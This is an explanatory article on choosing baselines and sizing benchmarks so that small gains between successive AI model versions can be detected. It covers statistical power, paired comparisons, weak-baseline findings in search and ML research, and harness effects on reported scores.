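# Choosing baselines for detecting small gains between successive AI model versions

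## Why small gains between model versions are hard to see

AI developers release new versions of their models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, and test each one before release. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The baseline is whatever they compare the new model's result with, most often its predecessor. Almost any test will detect a large improvement, but whether a test detects a small one depends on the baseline, the number of questions and how much the scores vary by chance.

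Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, each marked right or wrong. The predecessor gets 400 right (80%) and the new model gets 410 (82%). The ten extra correct answers could come from a real improvement or from luck.

Luck affects the scores because another 500 questions on the same subject might have suited the predecessor better, and because most models do not always answer the same question the same way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool of similar ones. A model's true performance is the score it would get on the whole pool. The gain is the new model's true performance minus the baseline's. It can't be observed directly, so the benchmark gives only an estimate, called the observed gain, which here is +2 points.

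A higher score can come from an easier test, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. In this example, both models answer the same 500 questions under the same conditions, so any difference in their scores must come from skill or luck.

### How far chance can move a score

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. For right-or-wrong questions it depends on the share of right answers, p, and the number of questions, n:

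standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The predecessor's standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or about 1.8 points, and the new model's is about 1.7. The difference between the scores is more uncertain than either score. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points, which is larger than the observed gain.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, usually extending 1.96 standard errors on either side. Ranges calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of tests. In the example, the range runs from about −2.9 to +6.9 points, so the new model could be anywhere from almost 3 points worse than its predecessor to almost 7 points better.

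An observed gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when this interval excludes zero. With 500 questions, that requires a lead of about 4.9 points, or 25 extra right answers instead of ten. Two models with the same true score of 81% would differ by at least ten right answers about 40% of the time.

A wider gap between two models' scores is not always better evidence that one model is better. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and gives them scores on three real benchmarks. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, even though it is the smallest of the three and counting wins would favour Dreadnought.

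### Two ways to get a release decision wrong

A developer acting on such a result can make two errors. A false alarm occurs when chance raises the score of a version that is no better than the old one, and the developer ships it. Users then go through the trouble of switching for no benefit. A missed gain occurs when chance or a small test hides a real improvement, and the developer discards the better version. Missed gains are easy to overlook because nobody reports that a discarded model was good.

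When there is no true difference between two model versions, a test at the 5% significance level will still find a significant one in only one case out of twenty, and half of those results will favour the old model. The significance level does not limit how often a test misses a real gain. That depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a gain of a stated size if the gain is real.

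Suppose the new model in the example truly is 2 points better. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the observed gain has to reach 4.9 points to be significant, which will happen only about one time in eight (a power of roughly 12%). A developer who ships only on a significant result would reject this real improvement the other seven times.

The obvious alternative is to ship whichever model scores higher. Miller criticizes the field for running evaluations with a "highest number is best" mentality, but this rule would ship the truly better model nearly four times in five. It would also ship a new version that is only as good as the old one nearly half the time. Which of the two rules is less bad depends on how much harm an unnecessary switch does, and statistics can't determine that. A test of 500 questions provides too little information for any rule to avoid both errors, and changing the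 threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

It therefore helps to calculate, before running a test, how small a gain it could reliably detect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain that a test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For 500 questions at these scores, it is about 7 points, so the benchmark is reasonable for finding a 7-point improvement but poor for finding a 2-point one. Miller recommends this calculation for deciding whether an evaluation with a fixed set of questions is worth running.

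### What a smaller gain costs in questions

The same reasoning, run backwards, gives the number of questions a test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / gain²

- n is the number of questions each model answers.
- 1.96 is the height of the bar for significance, in standard errors. It fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.
- 0.84 is the extra distance, again in standard errors, that gives 80% power.
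- The variance of the difference measures how much the new model's score minus the baseline's varies from question to question.
- The gain is the smallest true gain the test should catch, written as a fraction, so that 2 points is 0.02.

If there is no true gain, observed gains scatter around zero, and the significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors above zero. A true gain shifts the center of that scatter to its own value. For 80% of observed gains to exceed the threshold, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors above zero. The standard error of the difference is √(variance / n), so setting the gain equal to 2.8 times that and solving for n gives n = 2.8² × variance / gain².

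If each question is marked right or wrong and the two models' scores are independent, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 for the predecessor plus 0.82 × 0.18 for the new model, or about 0.308. By the formula, detecting a 2-point gain then takes about 6,000 questions, while the example has 500.

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number. The table uses a variance of 0.308 for every gain, which is slightly wrong for the larger gains but close enough to show the pattern.

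| True gain | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 8 points | about 380 |
| 4 points | about 1,500 |
| 2 points | about 6,000 |
| 1 point | about 24,000 |
| half a point | about 96,000 |

Small gains are hard to see mainly because the number of questions needed to detect a gain rises with the inverse square of its size. A developer whose versions used to improve by 8 points and now improve by 2 needs sixteen times as many questions to be equally sure of each step, and most benchmarks do not grow that much. HumanEval, with its 164 questions, has a minimum detectable effect of about 12 points for two models that score around 80%.

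Miller's worked example requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point gain, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. The table's assumptions would give about 2,700 for the same gain. The difference is due entirely to the variance, which Miller sets at 1/9, roughly a third of the table's 0.308. This lower value assumes that the two models answer the same questions, have partly correlated scores on them, and show no randomness from run to run. Comparing the models question by question does usually cut the variance, sometimes by a lot, but assuming no randomness is optimistic for a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The inverse-square rule still applies under Miller's assumptions, so a 1.5-point gain would need close to 3,900 questions.

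### Why close comparisons are now common

Detecting small gains matters because new frontier models often beat their predecessors by only a thin margin, and the next contender arrives soon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead through June 2026. The median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and no model since GPT-4 has lasted 100 days.

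Epoch counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, without testing for significance, and acknowledges that some leads ended because of differences within the confidence intervals. Counting only significant changes would make several leads moderately longer.

The most recent change of leader in that period rested on little evidence. In June 2026, as ProPakistani (2026) reported, Epoch announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160. In Epoch's analysis of leads, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again, by 161.29 to 161.00. In Epoch AI's later table, which includes models from August, Fable 5 leads by 162.48 to 161.71. Epoch refits the index whenever it adds benchmarks and models, which changes old scores slightly, and these changes were enough to swap the leaders twice. The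 90% intervals in the later table are about 6 points wide for both models. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, but a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that one is better.

On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its own. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported "a small Intelligence gain" over Carbon for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

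The gaps on single benchmarks are even smaller. Tabletowo, a Polish technology site, reports in *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 52.4% on a test of business processes, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2, and 82.5% on a test of drawing 3D parts, against 83.5%. If each business task were graded simply right or wrong, confirming a true 1-point difference near 50%, where the variance is greatest, would take about 39,000 tasks.

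Even a 5-point gain can be doubtful when a benchmark has few tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail and the two models' scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, larger than the gain. The benchmark gives partial credit, so the actual standard error is smaller, but calculating it requires the task-by-task scores.

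An extreme example is a September comparison by Ruby on Rails (2026), the web-framework project, in which Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs and its predecessor, Fable 5, passed 57. Even if we generously assume that all 63 runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a clear improvement, a clear decline or no change. The runs cost $75 with the new model and $146 with the old one, and Ruby on Rails sensibly names efficiency as the clearest difference between the two generations.

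### When the missed gain is a dangerous one

Some tests measure abilities that a developer would prefer the model not to have, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. A gain on these tests is a warning rather than good news. The arithmetic is the same, but missing a real gain does more harm than reporting a false one.

Suppose the 500 questions measure such an ability, and the new model's true score is 2 points higher than its predecessor's. The test will show no significant increase seven times out of eight. A safety report could truthfully state that result, and a hurried reader would take it to mean that the danger had not grown. But the result is weak evidence of that, because the test had little chance of detecting a 2-point rise. If the observed scores were again 80% and 82%, the interval would still include a rise of nearly 7 points. For a safety decision, the upper end of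 the interval matters at least as much as whether the interval includes zero.

The usual settings, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, are also poorly suited to this purpose because they allow a test to miss a real gain one time in five, four times the rate allowed for false alarms. That balance is defensible when the worst outcome is a mistaken claim of progress, but hard to defend when the worst outcome is releasing a more dangerous model under safeguards designed for a weaker one. Reducing missed gains to one in twenty while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% would raise the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gain from about 6,000 to about 10,000. A developer willing to accept a 20% false-alarm rate, and to investigate each alarm, could miss equally few gains with about 6,600 questions.

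## Deciding what to compare the new model with

The choice of baseline determines how large the gain is, and so how many questions a test needs to detect it. In the running example, the new model scores 82%, 2 points more than its predecessor, and detecting that gain takes about 6,000 questions. The gain over a much older model that scores 60% is 22 points, which takes about 63 questions to detect. The new model is 2 points behind a competitor's model that scores 84%.

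A developer who picks the baseline last can make almost any release look good. It is safer to start with the decision the result will inform, pick the baseline relevant to that decision, and only then check whether the test is affordable.

### Five baselines

Developers mostly choose among five baselines, and each answers a different question:

- The predecessor: did this update help?
- The strongest existing system, whoever made it: does the new model advance what is available?
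- A fixed reference, meaning an older version kept unchanged: how far has the line of models moved?
- No AI, meaning people who do the task without an AI system: what does AI add?
- Human experts: does the model reach their level?

Comparing a new model with its predecessor can give a different result from comparing it with the best model available. In Artificial Analysis' November ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor but came second to Claude Fable 5.2. On that index, the update helped OpenAI's existing customers but did not raise the best available score.

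A fixed reference is useful because small gains add up. Five successive gains of 2 points can each be too small for a benchmark to detect, but together they make 10 points, which a benchmark of about 270 questions would detect.

A "no AI" baseline is hard to define. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how much AI helps humans. These trials compare AI users with the status quo, which keeps changing as AI tools spread into ordinary work. Comparing AI users with people barred from using AI measures something different from comparing them with people who work as they normally would.

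Human baselines need the same care, because "human level" depends on which humans took the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The nonprofit behind it tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra is more efficient than a typical member of the public who finishes a level, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with expert puzzle solvers.

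### Why the easy comparison does not answer the hard question

Suppose a developer measures how often people complete a difficult task. Without AI, 20% succeed. With the old model 50% succeed, and with the new one 55%. Each person belongs to only one group, so the sample-size formula from the previous section applies, with people in place of questions. For 80% power it gives:

| Comparison | True difference | People per group | Total |
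|---|---|---|---|
| New model against no AI | 35 points | about 26 | about 52 in two groups |
| New model against old model | 5 points | about 1,560 | about 3,120 in two groups |
| Two separate trials, one result subtracted from the other | 5 points | about 2,570 | about 10,280 in four groups |

Comparing the new model with no AI requires few people because the difference is large. The difference between the two models is one seventh as large, which multiplies the number of people needed by 49. Outcomes also vary more when the success rate is near 50% than when it is 20%, which raises the multiplier to about 60.

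The small trial can't reliably measure the new model's gain over the old one. With 26 people per group, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 14 points, nearly three times the gain. The trial does show that the new model helps people a lot, but that was probably true of the old model as well.

Subtracting the results of two trials that each compared a model with no AI gives the right answer on average, but it takes many more participants than comparing the models directly. If one trial found that the new model adds 35 points over no AI, and an earlier one found that the old model adds 30, the estimated gain is 5 points. The true success rate without AI cancels out, but the chance errors of the two no-AI groups do not, because the groups contain different people. The result therefore contains the errors of four groups instead of two. Its variance is 0.8175,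 against 0.4975 for the direct comparison, so each group has to be about 64% larger for the same precision, and there are twice as many groups.

If both models share a single no-AI group in one trial, that group's result cancels out when one model's gain is subtracted from the other's, so it contributes nothing to the comparison of the models. Separate trials can also differ in ways that adding participants won't fix. If the second trial recruited more skilled people or set easier tasks, the difference between the trials' results includes the effects of those changes.

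An even worse shortcut is to compare only whether each model's trial found a significant effect. Suppose two models both raise success from 20% to 50%, and the developer tests each in its own trial with 26 people per group. Each trial has about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant effect, so in about 44% of such pairs, one trial will find an effect and the other will not. A careless reader will then conclude that one model works and the other doesn't.

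### What weak baselines did to search research

Even the right kind of baseline can be too weak. A system chosen as the strongest available is a demanding baseline only if it really is the strongest, and researchers have often used weaker ones.

A well-documented case comes from information retrieval, the research field behind search engines. Researchers test ranking methods on shared collections of documents and queries, many from TREC, a yearly evaluation where teams submit their systems' results. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the ranking.

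In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered results on TREC collections from papers at two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that search technology had improved over the decade. Many baselines scored below the median system originally submitted to TREC, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic one.

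*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues from the same group, reports that the 108 papers in the survey used 83 different test collections. Researchers had made many of these by cutting up or combining standard collections, so few results were directly comparable. On one standard collection, Terrier, a free search system that anyone could have used as a baseline, scored 0.248, beating all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005.

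Other researchers often overstate this work by citing it as proof that search made no progress at all. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the original graphs mixed experiments with short and long queries and compared them all with the best score, which usually came from long queries. When they looked at short queries alone, published methods had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection they replotted. The finding about weak baselines still held after this correction.

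The habit persisted ten years later. Lin (2018) complained that researchers in the field compared their methods with cherry-picked baselines. Yang, Lu and colleagues then checked this complaint on a single TREC collection from 2004 in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They searched the literature from 2005 to 2018 and extracted usable scores from 109 papers, 18 of which used neural networks.

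- In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median TREC submission.
- In 65 papers (60%), even the best result was below that of RM3, an older method that adds related words to the query, run with its default settings.
- Only 6 papers beat the best TREC submission, and the highest score of all dated from 2009.

Some of these papers were about speed or other goals rather than accuracy, so a low score was not always a failure.

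In the second half of the study, Yang and colleagues used five neural ranking models, one at a time, to reorder the results of a well-tuned RM3 system. Only DRMM improved the results significantly, raising average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. DRMM's original paper had reported a gain twice as large, from 0.255 to 0.279, but over a much weaker baseline. Even that improved score was lower than RM3 reaches by itself.

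The experiment used one toolkit's versions of the five models, trained on little data, and it predates today's language models, so the scores do not describe current search systems. But gains can shrink in the same way elsewhere. In the running example, a new technique might get its entire 2-point gain by fixing ten questions that the predecessor gets wrong. If a stronger system already answers eight of those ten correctly, adding the technique to that system gains only two questions, or 0.4 points.

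A technique that improves a weak baseline can make a strong system worse. Kharazmi and colleagues applied six techniques for making search results more varied to 71 sets of results from TREC participants. A significant improvement over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of an improvement over a strong one, and some strong systems got worse. Testing against several weak baselines at best made serious harm to a strong system less likely.

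### What happens when researchers re-tune the old baseline

A good method becomes a weak baseline if nobody tunes it. LoRA adapts a language model to a task with little compute by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Many papers propose improved versions. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 of these papers and found that 46 presented results under one fixed learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. They then trained the original method and nine improved versions across a wide range of settings. When each method used its own best learning rate, all ten performed within 1–2% of each other.

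*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives an example of this illusion. At one very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on a set of school maths problems, while the original LoRA scored 52.8%. The low learning rate favoured LoRA-GA, which starts training with much larger adjustments, so the 11-point gap doesn't establish that it is a better method. Such gains often disappeared when the researchers tried the full range of settings.

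Poorly tuned baselines have exaggerated the gains from new training algorithms. AdamW has long been the standard algorithm for language models, and developers of rival algorithms have claimed that theirs train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many of those claims relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe that several of the rival papers had copied made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the better rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast.

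Similar results come from quite different areas:

- McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning beats standard numerical methods on equations of fluid flow. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.
- *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports a piece of computer code that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. A public claim by Sakana shrank from 3.13 times to 1.49 times in the same way, with no change to the code.
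- *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a group of papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for good answers. A team that tried to replicate them found no improvement, because the papers had given the untrained models much lower scores than earlier tests had.

Most of these studies compare methods rather than successive releases of a model, but a developer comparing releases runs the same risk. Engineers who have spent weeks adjusting prompts and settings to a new model may run its predecessor with whatever settings they already have. If that lowers the predecessor's score by a few points, it would be enough to create the whole gain in the running example.

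### Finding the strongest existing system

Which system is strongest depends on the task and the conditions, so a developer has to decide on those conditions before looking at any scores.

Whether to include unreleased systems in the comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A customer can only buy what is on sale, so the baseline for a purchase should be the strongest available system. A developer deciding whether a new training method works should compare the new model with its own best model, released or not. Outsiders usually cannot test a competitor's internal models, and in that case they should claim to have beaten "the best public system" rather than "the state of the art".

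Tools can matter more than the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed all the levels when it ran inside software built by Nvidia. A developer who saw only the 30.2% score would have badly underestimated what was already possible. If the new model will have a code interpreter or a search engine, the candidates for strongest system should have it too.

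The remaining condition is cost, because a system that answers each question a hundred times and takes a vote may top the ranking at a price no user would pay. A developer can set a spending limit per task and look for the best system under it, or compare systems at several spending levels. Either is fine if the developer reports the price with the result.

Using the system with the highest published score as the baseline introduces a bias, because the top score in a list is partly due to luck. If ten systems all have a true score of 80%, with independent standard errors of 1.8 points, the highest of their measured scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, too high. A new model that truly scores 82% will then seem worse than the 82.8% baseline, even though it is better than all ten systems. With a hundred equal systems, the average overestimate grows to about 4.5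 points.

In practice the bias is often smaller, because systems that answer the same questions share some of the luck in their scores, and a system far better than the rest will come first without luck. The bias is largest when the systems are close in ability, as they are when developers look for small gains.

The developer can fix this by using the old scores only to choose the baseline, then rerunning the chosen system alongside the new model, preferably on fresh questions. Rerunning it on the old questions removes the effect of lucky variation in its answers, but it may still benefit from questions that happened to suit it.

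Scores can be wrong for other reasons too. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the score listed for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A developer who had used any of these numbers as a baseline could have been several points off.

The same selection bias inflates the new model's score if the developer tried many candidates and kept the best. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found a severe case in automated methods that search for the best "scaffold", a program that calls a language model several times to solve a problem, here from a mathematics competition. The methods scored each candidate on three passes through the problems and kept the top scorer. On a separate test set,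 the winners' scores fell sharply, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. An elaborate search method called ShinkaEvolve had also seemed to differ from random sampling after three passes, but after ten, the probability that its scaffold was the better one was 0.49, or about even odds.

### Giving the baseline the same chances

The two models should get the same information about the task, the same tools, the same amount of tuning and the same budget. Their prompts and other settings don't always have to be identical, because the same setting can suit one model and handicap the other, as a fixed learning rate does with LoRA.

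Information in the prompt is easy to overlook. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a puzzle about packing circles into a square. With its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, it reached the best known result in all three runs. With a bare description of the problem, it did so in one of three. Three runs are very few, but a competitor tested without the hints would clearly be at a disadvantage. A simple method that samples programs in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems when both had equal prompts and $20 per problem.

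A technical limit can do similar damage unnoticed. *AutoTuneBench* describes an experiment in which a default setting cut off the model's replies at 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Of 148 replies, 97.3% stopped at exactly that length, and most of the resulting programs were broken. The model looked incapable only because its replies were cut off. If a new model writes shorter answers than its predecessor, such a limit will produce a gain by itself.

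The amount of computation each system uses matters because many systems improve when they can make more attempts. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of cooperating AI agents with a single agent. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

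Some gains remain when budgets are matched, though. *EvoMAS* (2026), which presents a system that designs such teams automatically, let its baselines use as many tokens as the system did on a benchmark of software repairs. A single agent solved 33.6% of the tasks with 2.3 million tokens, and the same share when it ran in a loop and used 29 million. Picking the best of ten attempts raised this to 37.8% and used 40 million tokens. EvoMAS beat all of these, and its lead at a matched budget was 7.7 points when both sides used the model Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These are the developers' own figures, but a lead at a matched budget is much more convincing than one over a single run that used few tokens.

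The clearest example of an unequal set-up comes from ARC-AGI-3, on which ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and available tools. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

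| Harness | Astra's best score | Cost of that run | Score with reasoning effort set to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 | 35.2% |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both rows. Changing the harness changed the score by 37 points, and the higher-scoring run also cost less. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be luck, but a gap this large appeared at every level of reasoning effort.

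A widely shared comparison took scores from different rows, setting Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent gain of 92 points. TNW, which had published the comparison itself, explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the gain is 55 points. That gain is so large that the mistake did not change the direction of the result. If the true gain were 2 points, a harness effect one twentieth the size of this one would be enough to double the gain or wipe it out.

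Sol had the same handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Comparing this 38.3% with Astra's 99.9% would also be unequal, because Sol's score comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones that Astra played.

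OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize wants a shared interface that favours no company, and now reports both results separately. Both positions are reasonable, because a customer choosing a product wants to know how each model performs with its own developer's software, or harness, while someone studying whether the model itself has improved should hold the harness constant. If a release changes the model and the harness together, the developer can run the old and new models in both harnesses. Comparing the old model's scores in the two harnesses shows how much of the improvement users could have had without a new model.

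### Matching the baseline to the decision

| Decision | Main baseline | Second baseline, if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the current version for existing users | Predecessor | Strongest existing system, if users can easily switch supplier |
| Claim a new state of the art | Strongest existing system, rerun | None |
| Choose a model to buy | Strongest system within the budget | The system in use now |
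| Report progress over several releases | Fixed reference | Predecessor |
| Judge whether a model helps people do something harmful | No AI | Predecessor |
| Hand experts' work over to a model | Human experts | Experts using the current AI system |

A decision needs two baselines when it depends on both a level and a change. Suppose the task in the trial with separate groups of users is dangerous. The new model raises success from 20% with no AI to 55%, but that is only 5 points more than with the old model. A developer who compares it only with the old model may conclude that little has changed. If the old model is already on the market, the 5 points measure what this release would add. The 35-point rise over no AI shows how much is at stake if the safeguards fail, and is also relevant to whether the old model should have been on the market.

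When the predecessor was worse than the version before it, that earlier version is worth using as a second baseline. A gain over the predecessor may only restore what users had lost, and comparing the new model with the earlier version will show whether it does.

When a judge compares written answers from several models against those of a single model, called the anchor, the strongest model is often the wrong choice of anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that middling models make better anchors. They recommend comparing two models directly when there is a natural baseline.

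Each additional baseline adds another comparison that could be significant by chance. A developer who uses two should write down beforehand which comparison the release depends on, or whether the new model has to pass both.

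## Setting the smallest gain worth detecting and the size of the test

Once a developer has picked a baseline, the next step is to decide how small a gain the test should detect. The smallest gain worth detecting is the smallest one that would change what the developer does. Developers can't derive this number from statistics, but they can use statistics to calculate the test size from it.

### Working back from the decision

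Suppose a company uses the model in the running example to answer customers' questions. Switching to the new version costs $32,000 in retesting and rewritten prompts. Each wrong answer costs $2 of staff time, and the company expects the new version to answer 800,000 questions before a later version replaces it. Each added point of accuracy prevents 8,000 wrong answers and saves $16,000, so the switch pays for itself at a gain of 2 points. A company with a tenth of the traffic would need a gain of 20 points, which means a perfect score, so the test wouldn't be worth running.

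Researchers often have much less to base this choice on. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a study large enough to detect a 25% drop in a model's power to persuade people. The researchers reasoned that a model would still be very persuasive after such a drop, but they admit, "We have no scientific justification for this number." A rough number with a stated reason is still useful if researchers choose it before seeing the results. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much the wording of a prompt sways AI judges, treats differences below 0.02 as too small to matter, and reports that its researchers set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Disclosing this helps, but a developer who has already seen a gain of 1.2 points will find it easy to decide that 1 point is enough.

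The smallest gain worth detecting differs from the smallest gain the budget can detect. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) write in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* that the minimum detectable effect should ideally be so small that anything below it has no practical meaning, but that the budget usually determines it. If a company can afford to detect only gains of 5 points or more, its test is weak, and a 2-point gain is still worth $32,000 to it.

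The smallest gain worth detecting is also different from the gain the developer expects. If past releases improved by 4 points but a gain of 2 points is enough to break even, a test sized for 4 points will miss many worthwhile gains.

Jarmak advises separating statistical from engineering importance while designing the test. In a very large test, a 0.2-point gain can be statistically significant, but the company should still not switch, because the gain is below the 2-point break-even. Even in a test sized to detect a 2-point gain, a significant result shows only that the gain is above zero. The whole confidence interval has to lie above 2 points to show that the gain exceeds break-even. If the true gain is 4 points, showing this takes about as many questions as showing that a 2-point gain is above zero, because the difference to detect is 2 points in both cases.

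### Why only the disagreements count

The earlier calculation of 6,000 questions treated the two models' scores as independent. In practice, both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, a correlation that a paired comparison uses.

For each question, subtract the old model's score from the new model's. The difference is +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. Let b be the share of questions that only the new model gets right and c the share that only the old model gets right. The average difference, which is the gain, is b − c. Both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the average squared difference is b + c. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

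variance of the difference = b + c − (b − c)²

For a 2-point gain the last term is 0.0004, so the variance nearly equals the share of questions on which the models disagree. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, the benchmark's difficulty doesn't appear in the formula.

The same variance can be written in terms of the two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their scores:

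variance of the difference = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 0 if the old model's result on a question tells us nothing about the new model's, and it rises as they share more right and wrong answers. For scores of 80% and 82% and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.308 − 0.154 = 0.154, half the unpaired value. The models then disagree on about 15% of the questions, and the 500 results look roughly like this:

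| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 366 | 44 |
| New model wrong | 34 | 56 |

McNemar's test ignores the 422 questions on which both models had the same result. If the models are equally good, each of the other 78 questions is equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as the observed 44 to 34 would then happen about 31% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a gain.

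When there are many disagreements, a quick version of the test is to divide the lead by the square root of the number of disagreements and check whether the result exceeds 1.96. Here the result is 10 / √78, or 1.13. The new model would have needed a lead of 18 questions to pass, compared with 25 in the unpaired test.

The number of disagreements can matter more than the size of the lead. In every row below, the new model has ten more right answers out of 500:

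| Questions on which the models disagree | Split | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equal | Questions needed to detect a true 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 (independent scores) | 82 to 72 | 47% | about 6,000 |
| 78 (correlation of about 0.5) | 44 to 34 | 31% | about 3,000 |
| 40 | 25 to 15 | 15% | about 1,600 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4% | about 800 |

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, reports that injecting evidence changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, while a different way of selecting video frames changed it on many more. With the same number of questions, a 3-point effect from injecting evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point effect from frame selection.

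### From the gain to the number of questions

The formula for the number of questions stays the same, with the paired variance in place of the unpaired one:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.154 / 0.02² ≈ 3,000

Pairing halves the number of questions needed and requires no extra runs, since both models would answer the same questions anyway. With the 500 questions in the example, the minimum detectable effect falls from 6.9 points to 4.9, still far above 2 points. The power to detect a true 2-point gain rises from about 12% to about 21%, so the test would miss it about four times out of five. Detecting that gain with 90% power instead of 80% takes about 4,000 questions, even with pairing.

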